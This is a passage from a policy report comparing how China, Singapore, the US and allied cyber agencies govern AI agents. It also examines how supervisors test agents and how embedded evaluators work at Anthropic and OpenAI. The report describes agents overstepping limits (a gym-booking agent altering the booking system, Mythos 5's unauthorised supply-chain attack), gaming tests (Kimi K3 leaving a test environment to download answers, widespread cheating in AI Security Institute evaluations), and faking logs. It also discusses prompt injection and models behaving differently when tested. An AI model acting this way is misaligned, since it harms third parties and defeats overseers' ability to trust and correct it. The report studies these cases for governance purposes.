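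A second conflict arises from the state's own use of agents. The Opinions encourage agents that help approve permits, review evidence in court cases, evaluate public tenders and watch for threats to public safety. A person who is refused a permit on an agent's advice would be complaining to one part of the government about another. Local governments adopted OpenClaw while national agencies were warning about it, which suggests that officials who want a new tool do not always follow central guidance.

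Involving sector regulators helps somewhat. A health authority will probably care more about patients than about the number of agents in hospitals, and the Opinions give such authorities a say in which uses to allow. The Opinions do not specify whether these authorities can overrule the three ministries.

### Security and control of content

Chinese authorities use the same documents to protect computer systems and to control what content AI may produce. The Opinions call for agents to follow "mainstream societal values" and for institutions experienced in content review to help. They also promote the use of agents to guide public opinion. Framework 3.0 names illegal output as the danger of injection attacks against models, although its section on agents also covers hijacked goals. The committee also counts other countries' export controls among AI's supply-chain risks.

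A Chinese certificate is harder for supervisors in other countries to interpret because a single overall grade would not show whether an agent might have passed because it resists hidden instructions or because it avoids forbidden topics. Developers also have limited time for testing, so time spent on an assistant's political answers leaves less for checking its payment controls.

Technical security tests can be separated from ideological ones. The four agent risks in Framework 3.0 closely resemble the weaknesses that Western cybersecurity agencies describe, and a test of whether an agent pays a doctored invoice has nothing to do with ideology. If the Chinese authorities published results for each test, foreign supervisors could use the technical results and ignore the rest.

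### Whether China needs a general AI law

Chinese lawmakers have so far preferred to add AI provisions to existing laws. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* cites the revision of the Cybersecurity Law as an example and notes that the revision created no new binding duties for AI developers. Lawmakers are also considering a general AI law. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, included AI legislation in its 2025 and 2026 work plans but has published no official draft, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

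Legal scholars have written their own drafts. A group led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law prefer a risk-based system with stronger governance of the most advanced models. Both drafts are about 30 pages long. In April 2026, a group at Nanjing University published a 13-page alternative that would set out principles and leave the details to later rules.

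Others think such a law would be premature. Two articles in state media that month argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic AI law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. British regulators make much the same argument against detailed rules on agents. The argument applies to a long statute full of technical requirements, but much less to a short one that settles who may order a recall and how a company can challenge the order.

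China appears to be moving towards a basic, comprehensive AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported, after a planning commission press conference on 3 November, that the country would speed up work on one.

The Nanjing draft indicates what such a law could add for agents. It gives separate duties to developers, providers, deployers and users, and its high-risk category includes AI used in finance, healthcare, employment and the courts. It would also give rights to people affected by AI. Four of its articles limit the state's use of AI, and ministries that promote agents in government are unlikely to impose such limits on themselves.

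## Voluntary frameworks and security guidance: Singapore, the United States and allied cyber agencies

China's Implementation Opinions bind few companies directly, but they are addressed to regulators that have their own powers. The guidance on agents from Singapore, the United States and several allied cyber agencies is not backed by regulators in this way, and companies decide for themselves whether to follow it.

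### The case for guidance before law

A detailed law on agents written today would have to settle questions that engineers have not yet resolved. Most login systems, for example, assume that an account belongs to one person, so they work poorly for an agent that serves several people with different permissions or creates other agents to do part of its job. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes several solutions that companies and standards bodies are still developing. A statute that required one of them could tie companies to the wrong technology for years, whereas companies can depart from voluntary guidance if they have a better method.

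Agencies can also revise guidance quickly. Singapore launched its framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to SingaporeLegalAdvice's *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?*. By 20 May IMDA had collected feedback from more than 60 companies and published a new version, which it updated again on 5 June. The new version covers risks from groups of agents and includes advice on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that had worried Chinese agencies in March.

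Voluntary guidance can acquire legal force. If a hotel chain writes a published standard into its contract with a software supplier, the supplier breaches the contract by ignoring the standard. After an accident, a court may ask why a company disregarded well-known advice. The law firm Pillsbury encouraged institutions to take part in American work on agent standards before those standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows the US government's risk framework for generative AI or a comparable one.

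### Singapore's framework

IMDA wrote its framework for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Its four parts cover the stages from planning an agent to using it daily.

The first part is about limiting risk before deployment. IMDA separates what an agent can reach and change from how freely it decides what to do. An error does more damage if the agent handles sensitive data, can alter records as well as read them, or takes irreversible steps. Errors are more likely if the task is complex, the agent plans its own work, or it reads material from strangers. IMDA prefers limits in the software to limits in the agent's instructions, because the model may not follow instructions. For example, a company that does not want an agent to delete files should block the delete command.

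Dayos, a software company, applied this approach to its own IT help desk. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

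The second part assigns responsibility to people. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams try to break them, and users report problems. A company that buys an agent should set out each side's obligations in the contract. If the supplier will not explain how its agent handles data, the company should consider giving the agent less access. IMDA wants people to approve high-stakes and irreversible actions, but accepts that they cannot continuously watch large numbers of agents.

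The third part covers technical controls. Companies should test the whole chain of actions as well as the final answer, and repeat the tests, because an agent may act differently on the same input. Google and three Singaporean agencies, including IMDA, ran such tests on agents that operate a computer by reading the screen and clicking. When one agent filled in applications for social assistance, it often included unnecessary personal details. In another trial, an agent sometimes followed a malicious chatbot's instruction to visit an arbitrary website. A tester who checked only whether the agent finished its job could miss both faults.

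IMDA also advises companies to release agents gradually, monitor them and decide in advance which changes require a fresh review. A new model or tool would normally require one. These reviews partly solve the problem that an agent can gain a new permission the day after an inspection, if the company enforces its own rule.

The fourth part concerns users, who should know what the agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact when it fails. Employees also need enough practice to do the work themselves, so that someone could still order timber if the furniture maker's purchasing agent went offline for a week.

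The company then judges whether the remaining risk is tolerable. This is reasonable when the company would bear the loss, but much less so when a customer or a stranger would.

### From capabilities to controls

GovTech, the Singaporean government's technology agency, has a more mechanical method for choosing controls. Its *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* (ARC) distinguishes baseline risks, which every agent has, from risks that come with a particular capability, such as running code or making payments.

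Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, explain why they classify capabilities rather than tools. Many search tools do the same thing, while a single connection to a code-hosting site may allow a dozen different actions. Separate rules for each tool would be inconsistent and soon out of date. Their method has five steps:

1. The developer lists the agent's components, the design of the system around it and its capabilities.
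2. The developer looks up the matching risks in a register of 46. Each risk has a source, a resulting harm and a way of failing: the agent errs, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool malfunctions.
3. The organisation scores each risk from one to five for impact and for likelihood, and sets aside those that fall below its chosen threshold on either scale.
4. The developer applies the controls for the risks that remain. Level 0 controls are mandatory within the framework, level 1 controls allow some adaptation, and level 2 controls are recommended for high-risk systems.
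5. The organisation decides whether it can accept the risk that is left.

The furniture maker's purchasing agent reads email, keeps a supplier file and pays invoices. The table applies the method to four of the agent's risks, with illustrative scores and a threshold of three on both scales.

| Source | Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Matching controls, with level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and data management | An email contains hidden instructions | 4 | 4 | Filter inputs for injected instructions (0); scan outside files (0) |
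| Memory | False bank details enter the supplier file | 4 | 3 | Restrict what the agent can store (0); filter what it stores (1); log every change (2) |
| Business transactions | The agent makes a payment that nobody properly authorised | 4 | 3 | User confirms the payment (1); separate program carries it out (1); confirmation through another channel if there are warning signs (2) |
| File and data management | The agent overloads the database | 1 | 2 | None, because the risk is below the threshold |

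A filter might have caught the thief's white text, but Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that filters trained on past attacks may miss new ones. A phone call to the timber supplier would have been more reliable, but the register places confirmation through another channel only at level 2. Human confirmation of "high-impact or irreversible" tool actions is a level 0 control, though a busy firm might not put paying an ordinary invoice in that category.

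The threshold matters as much as the list of controls. Khoo and colleagues use a likelihood threshold of four for one of their examples, a research agent. With that threshold, the furniture maker would set aside both the memory risk and the payment risk, and would keep few controls besides the filters. A one-point change in a rough estimate would therefore remove the controls most directly tied to payments.

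ARC is still useful because it makes developers consider what an agent can do before they choose protections. But it was published without an empirical evaluation, and the draft contains inconsistencies. For example, it counts 48 applicable risks for a hypothetical coding agent, although the register contains only 46.

### The American standards programme

The American programme began in January 2026, when CAISI issued a request for information and gave companies until 9 March to reply. According to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), CAISI was concerned that security risks could affect public safety, undermine consumers' confidence and slow adoption.

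On 17 February, before the replies were due, NIST launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST described three strands of work:

- Industry-led standards: NIST holds technical meetings and looks for gaps, while companies take the lead in writing standards. It also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies.
- Open protocols: NIST supports community-led, open-source work on the common rules by which agents connect to tools and to one another.
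- Research: NIST studies agents' security and identity, and asked for comments on a paper about identity by 2 April.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page lists a second purpose for the programme: "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". The Chinese ministries also combine promotion with security, but NIST has no power to recall an agent or to approve its use in hospitals.

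In December 2025, before the initiative began, NIST published a preliminary draft of a related cybersecurity profile for AI. The profile adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI in defence and resisting attacks that use AI. Because it covers AI in general, it is most useful to a company that already has a security programme and needs to fit agents into it.

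NIST promised research and guidelines on agents "in the months ahead", and some publications followed in the autumn. The October document on incidents and the November draft taxonomy of attacks, both described earlier, mainly supply common terms. These terms help companies compare incidents and write contracts, but they do not settle whether the furniture maker should let its agent pay invoices.

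### Whether American law addresses agents directly

No US federal statute appears to set security or supervision duties specifically for AI agents. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (May 2026) listed developments that were speeding up regulation of agents around the world, of which the American ones were government procurement requirements and NIST's initiative. The law firm nevertheless advised organisations to keep "defensible records of risk mitigation", because it expected the demands on them to grow.

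US federal law has recognised software agents since the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000, which defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program that acts without a person reviewing the action at the time. Under the Act, using such a program does not by itself invalidate a contract, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person bound. The furniture maker's agent would fit this definition well. The Act helps decide whether the agent's order for timber is legally valid, but does not set requirements for how securely the agent must work.

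State laws go somewhat further. The California and New York laws on large developers can apply to the companies whose models run agents, and since January 2026 California has barred defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. These laws cover agents as one kind of AI but do not set up a system for supervising them, which is why state attorneys general turned to consumer-protection law after the Hugging Face breach.

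### What the cyber agencies advise

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published guidance that is more cautious than Singapore's. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since an organisation may be able to simplify or drop the task instead.

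They sort the dangers into five groups, each with a hypothetical case or example:

- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs, as in the procurement case described earlier.
- Design and configuration: a customer-support agent relies on permissions checked only at start-up. An attacker who compromises its scheduling tool can therefore use functions that should need fresh approval, and then moves on to agents that handle refunds.
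- Behaviour: an agent with the goal of keeping a system running turns off security updates, because updates require restarts.
- Structure: several agents pass vague tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources, and some then accept others' invented results as true.
- Accountability: a group of agents makes a wrong payment, and the scattered records do not show which of them caused it.

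The recommended controls are organised by stage of the agent's life cycle. Designers should give each agent its own identity and build in points where a person can interrupt it. Developers should test it with simulated attacks in a closed environment, restrict it to approved tools and keep a working earlier version they can restore. Organisations that deploy it should give it little access at first and extend that access as they gain experience, and the agent should stop and ask when it is uncertain. During operation, they should monitor its internal steps as well as its results.

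In one of the agencies' examples, an employee asks an agent that installs software updates to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has broad access to the files, so it does both and destroys evidence that the employee wants gone. Narrower access would have prevented this, as would following the agencies' advice to hold every request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The agencies add that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent could make it decide that no actions need approval.

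The guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices and, unlike ARC, does not grade them by importance. A furniture maker with twelve employees cannot assign a team to them as a large bank can. For such a firm, the most useful advice is probably the sentence about low-risk tasks. Following it would have kept the agent away from the company's bank account.

Low-risk tasks can be hard to identify in advance, though. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an agent booking classes at an Australian gym that altered the booking system to reserve places further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. Few people would have called a gym booking risky beforehand, and the customer who lost a place had not chosen to use an agent.

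### Who follows the guidance and who checks

The best public evidence of uptake is in IMDA's own framework, which includes 14 case studies from companies and public bodies. They show that large organisations can put the advice into practice. For example, the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, and MSD is building automatic enforcement of its rules before it allows the highest levels. By default, MSD also lets agents that come with purchased software work only within that software, because no supplier has tested every combination with other companies' products.

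But IMDA asked for examples of responsible deployment, so companies with poor controls had little reason to reply. Those that did reply gave more detail about savings than about safety. Dayos and Cyber Sierra, for example, report savings but no error rates. Dayos says its help-desk agent cut licensing costs by $121,000 a year, and Cyber Sierra, a compliance-software company, says its agent cut a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes.

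It is also hard to tell how much the framework changed anyone's behaviour. GovTech's phased release of coding agents, one of the best examples in the collection, began in October 2025, three months before IMDA published the framework. The release started with GovTech's own staff and low-risk systems, without connections to outside tool servers, and is now expanding to other agencies. Some of the other organisations may also have been describing what they already did.

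Nobody outside the company has to check whether it follows these frameworks. IMDA's framework does not provide for inspectors, certificates or penalties, and the cyber agencies present their document as general guidance. Under ARC, a central team in the same organisation audits what developers declare. This is a real check in a government with many departments, but in a small company the developer and the auditor may be the same person.

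Some companies voluntarily commission outside tests of their agents. The property developer City Developments had the consultancy Knovel test whether users of its internal agent could obtain information they were not authorised to see. Knovel logged in through seven accounts with different access rights and asked about restricted subjects indirectly, over several questions. Companies that expect to fail such a test are unlikely to volunteer for one, but a supervisor could require it.

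After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate reminded the public of its guidance. In July, it had already repeated its advice on live monitoring and ways to halt an agent (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Reminders may persuade a careful company that had overlooked something, but they do little about a company that has read the advice and decided that following it costs too much.

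### Where the guidance agrees and where it differs

Singapore's framework and the allied guidance agree on the main protections: narrow permissions, named people who answer for the agent, and monitoring after release. NIST's work on security, identity and incidents supports similar protections. This agreement is some evidence that the basic practices are sound, although NIST's work and the allied guidance are not independent, because two American agencies helped write the allied guidance. Chinese guides recommend much the same technical controls.

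They differ most on how far companies should go in using agents. One of IMDA's case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that caps the total transfer. The agent never sees salaries or bank details, which stay in protected hardware that also blocks any action outside the authorisation. This design is far stronger than the furniture maker's. Yet the allied guidance, read literally, would still rule out using an agent for payroll, because the work is sensitive and not low-risk.

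The difference partly reflects the agencies' roles. Cyber agencies deal with the consequences when defences fail, and their readers include operators of power grids and military systems. IMDA wants organisations to adopt agents with greater confidence, and it also covers matters that the cyber agencies mostly leave aside, such as unfair hiring decisions and employees losing their skills. NIST concentrates on making agents from different companies work together securely, and leaves more of the detail to industry.

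Supervisors would find the allied rule easier to enforce, because an inspector can see that an agent runs the payroll and would not have to assess the quality of its protective hardware. But the agencies do not define a low-risk task precisely enough for a binding rule. IMDA's factors would be a reasonable starting point, especially whether the agent can change records and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The gym booking suggests also considering whether a mistake would affect someone who never agreed to the agent's use.

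## Whether supervisors can see and test what they supervise

Singapore's framework and the allied cyber guidance leave companies to check their own agents. An authority that wants to check for itself needs to know which agents people use, what those agents can do and how their developers tested them. Public sources contain only part of this information, and most outsiders who have looked further had the companies' permission.

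### What outsiders can learn about agents

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer and colleagues documented 30 agents. They chose widely used products that act with a high degree of independence, because these probably have the greatest effect on the world. The 30 include chat assistants that can also act, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms for automating office work. For each, the researchers recorded information under six headings: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety.

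Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that worked at the highest levels of autonomy.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) had already found that developers described their agents' capabilities and uses in some detail but gave little information on safety and risk management. The selection rules changed between the two editions, so comparing them cannot show whether disclosure improved.

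An index of this kind measures disclosure rather than safety. A developer may have tested an agent thoroughly and published nothing, and a supervisor with the power to demand documents could find that out. The index also focuses on popular products, so it leaves out agents from small firms, such as the agent the furniture maker uses to pay its suppliers.

Figures on how widely people use agents are patchier still. Muse has 11 million users, but that count does not show what permissions they granted. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, analysed 177,000 tools that developers had built for agents. Tools that change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of use over 16 months. That suggests agents increasingly do the kind of work that concerned CAISI. However, a supervisor could not work out from either figure how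 many agents can pay an invoice.

### How ready 24 countries are

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) compares how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI, including agents. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income and three are poorer. The assessment uses 22 indicators in six areas: institutions, technical safety and evaluation, verification and compliance, monitoring and response, accountability, and international coordination.

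The researchers started with 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They then graded each indicator S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. Each grade requires a particular combination of answers, so a country cannot make up for lacking an essential measure by having many minor ones. To get an A on standards, for example, a country must have national AI standards, take part in the main international committee and meet at least one further condition, such as having a certification scheme. The researchers treat S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements".

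| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Identifying and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Independent verification and compliance review | More than 40% |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Less than 40% |
| Agents' permissions, responsibility and traceability | About one-third |
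| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
| Controls on deployment | About one-fifth |

Countries do best at work that officials can do from their desks, such as writing standards and publishing warnings, and worse at testing systems or stopping companies from releasing them. Even the result for agents describes only about eight countries, one-third of the 24.

The evidence is public material up to 31 August 2026, and records of actions such as enforcement go back to January 2024. A "no" means that the researchers found nothing in the sources they searched, and they acknowledge that an arrangement may exist without public evidence. Three of their other choices affect the results for agents:

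- EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so one law can raise three countries' grades.
- General cybersecurity and data-protection rules do not count unless they mention AI. This puts Britain at a disadvantage because its regulators rely on such rules, although their decisions about particular AI products do count.
- One question about agents asks whether logs and traceability are disclosed, and the researchers looked for the answer in companies' technical documents. A country with unusually open companies could therefore appear better supervised than it is.

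The authors also have a stake in the subject. The World Internet Conference (2026) is based in Beijing, and its founders include Alibaba, Tencent and CNCERT, the Chinese agency that warned about OpenClaw. The writing group came from two Chinese universities, a Beijing safety institute and the conference's staff. Contributors included Baidu and Huawei, but also the British Standards Institution. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University is one of the programme's leaders, according to China Daily (2025).

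China is among the countries assessed, and the questions about deployment controls and registration give credit for filing systems, which China already uses. The researchers published no overall scores or ranking, which limits the room for favouritism. Their main finding, that most governments are weak at testing and incident reporting, also does not obviously favour any country. The general pattern seems more trustworthy than any one country's grade.

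### What government laboratories test

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known government laboratory for testing advanced AI. It was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 systems in about two years, examining their abilities in areas including cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. The institute does research and has no enforcement role, and Anthropic and OpenAI work with it on security voluntarily.

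Several of the institute's tests involve agents. One measures whether an agent can break out of the closed environment it runs in. In another, the institute installed the agent OpenClaw on its own research platform and tried to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's recent work.

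AISI works with counterparts, including CAISI, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 it published an account of a joint exercise in which members tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The exercise was mainly meant to improve their methods, because testers can reach different results for the same agent. AISI later found that giving agents more computing power changed both their measured capability and how fast the technology seemed to be advancing. Two laboratories that gave the same agent different amounts of computing power might therefore disagree about whether it was dangerous.

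AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found it less capable at cyberattacks than the leading closed American models. About two weeks later, Frontier Security reported that the model had left a test environment to download the answers. A capability ranking would not have predicted this, because it does not measure what a model will do when it finds a flaw in the test.

### The December cyber-range result

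A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can let a model attack without harming anyone. Experts build AISI's ranges from connected machines, services and weaknesses. An agent starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete a chain of steps, such as stealing a password and using it to reach the next machine. The testers record how far it gets on its own.

In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these corporate attack simulations, after Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On 1 December, AISI reported a much stronger result in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both OpenAI models took over the simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network was hardened and its builders had not planted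 a way in, so the models had to do original security research to succeed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

Three conditions made the attack easier. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. The result is therefore good evidence of what these models can do when nothing restrains them, but weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells or about an attack on a bank whose security team would notice an intruder and cut off its access.

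A supervisor can still learn a lot from an artificial test. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on this range, so the institute could show rapid progress. A bank supervisor might reasonably ask how quickly each bank could detect an intruder that works this fast and this cheaply.

Test results also go out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI measures progress by the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. At the later rate, a supervisor that inspected annually would rely on badly outdated results for much of the year.

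Tests can mislead supervisors, and a government laboratory that runs them can cause the kind of harm it studies. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, so testers who count only solved tasks may overrate a model's skill. During a routine AISI cyber test in 2026, agents acted against real people and organisations. One model, Mythos 5, pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, tampering with software that others install. The institute has since tightened its security.

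### The case for inspecting development

Until recently, outside testers usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. METR (2026), a research organisation, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol this way for OpenAI in June. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version and access to the models' raw reasoning. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its account of the evaluation before publication. About two weeks after publication, agents running partly on GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face.

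*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that no examination of a finished model could have caught that problem. Companies use models internally long before release, and those models can already do damage. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent and how staff respond to an alert. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it.

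Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it hopes to do such inspections. The Hugging Face case still supports its argument, because an inspector who had seen only the finished GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned nothing about the unreleased research model or the early alerts.

METR tried a broader approach in February and March 2026, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger that agents working inside these companies might escape the companies' control. This is much closer to inspecting a company than to testing its product, but each company still had a say in what non-public information METR could disclose.

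### METR's inspectors at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outsiders ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, and that they can use internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

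METR published two reports in November that show how much this right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times the earlier rate.

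Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company gave a plausible reason, that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that evidence was removed and list the kinds affected, but readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows that an inspector can publicly disagree with the company it inspects. METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An agreement like the one OpenAI used in June would have let Anthropic keep such a finding private.

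### The four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Their access is narrower than METR's at Anthropic, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* flatly rejects comparing it to an employee's. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' publications and ask them to delay publishing.

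| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms that affect what the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developer; six people for four months | OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main readers, but Goodfire will also publish findings |
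| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, where a model learns from scored attempts | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks from early December | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The most serious weakness in these terms is the restriction on what Transluce can publish about internal models. If it discovered that an unreleased research model, like the one in the Hugging Face breach, was prone to breaking out of tests, it could not publish the result. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The board can then act on them, but outsiders, including public authorities, will not have the information unless someone passes it on.

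Apollo Research is also restricted in publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain the limits of its work publicly. But according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), it can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

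Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, criticised the arrangement in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in depth with employees outside an approved list. Under those conditions, an employee who knew of an ignored alert might hesitate to mention it. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

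The AI commentator Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI chose good assessors and deserves some credit for doing so voluntarily, but that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Both points are fair. Compared with METR's June evaluation, the new arrangements let outsiders examine training and internal use and explain publicly how the company's restrictions affected their work.

### What independence requires

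Anthropic says that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. But OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member who comes in, provides their devices and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. These arrangements have reasonable purposes, such as protecting secrets, but they also give OpenAI some control over how it is inspected.

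Personal ties are harder to regulate. The newsletter essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre. Gyges argues that METR is too small for the task and would not meet the legal standards of independence for accountants who audit companies. His most important objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

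Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom financial authorities sometimes place inside banks. Both work close to the staff and see problems early, but bank supervisors have more power. They are there by law, and the bank cannot remove them after an unwelcome finding. They can also press the bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only advise, publish or leave.

Redaction does more damage to a private evaluator such as METR than to a public one. Officials often have to keep trade secrets too, but they can act on a secret document by ordering a company to stop. METR's influence comes mainly from publication, so a company that redacts the evidence also weakens the pressure to respond.

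The EU's AI Office has a stronger legal position than British regulators, because a company that refuses its inspectors risks a penalty. British regulators have no comparable power over a new personal agent that falls outside their licensing rules, which is why they wrote to ministers in November. But officials with legal access may still not know where to look. An inspector with three days to read a million pages of training records may learn less than six specialists who spend four months on site.

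Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators will achieve little if they lack sufficient access and resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A law could address much of this by giving the authority a right of access and letting it appoint outside specialists to use that right on its behalf, as the AI Office already can. If the authority, rather than the company, chose and paid the specialists and received their full report, the company could keep its trade secrets from competitors without hiding the evidence from its supervisor.

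### Staff, budgets and the use of AI by supervisors

Such inspections take a lot of skilled labour. METR's study of research at Anthropic took roughly 27 weeks of full-time work to answer one main question at one company. If the AI Office repeated a study of that size at each of the 24 signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, it would need about 660 weeks of work, or some 14 specialists for a year. The office has a small staff and many other duties, so it could probably manage a few such inspections a year but not one at every signatory. These inspections would not cover the thousands of businesses that only use agents.

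Few figures on other supervisors' resources are public. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, but that number is now old. Its Alignment Project had raised £27 million by February 2026 and was funding 60 research projects. That money is for research and comes partly from outside partners, so it does not show what Britain spends on inspecting agents. The World Internet Conference's researchers ask whether a country has a public budget for AI governance and trains its civil servants, but not how large the budget is or how many inspectors the country employs. A country with only a handful of staff could therefore meet both criteria.

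AI tools could help a small team read far more evidence. A person who spent one minute on each of the 17,000 actions recorded in the Hugging Face breach would need about 280 hours, or seven working weeks. AISI has released a free tool, Transect, that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, pick out what to investigate and check their interpretation against the original record. AISI has also used advanced models to search its computer platform for faulty settings. These examples come from a research laboratory, so they are only limited evidence that ordinary regulators could do the same.

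Supervisors who use AI in this way would take on some of its weaknesses. A model that summarises an agent's records may miss the one action that mattered, and hidden instructions in those records could mislead it. Even an accurate summary could give a false account if agents had faked their logs, as some did in the Hugging Face breach. Officials need to compare a sample of the summaries with the original records, and check those records against other evidence, such as data from the victim's systems.

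Supervisors also need models they can use for investigations, since safeguards on commercial models can block investigators, as Hugging Face found. A regulator could negotiate special access with a developer in advance, or run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would also keep the evidence in-house.

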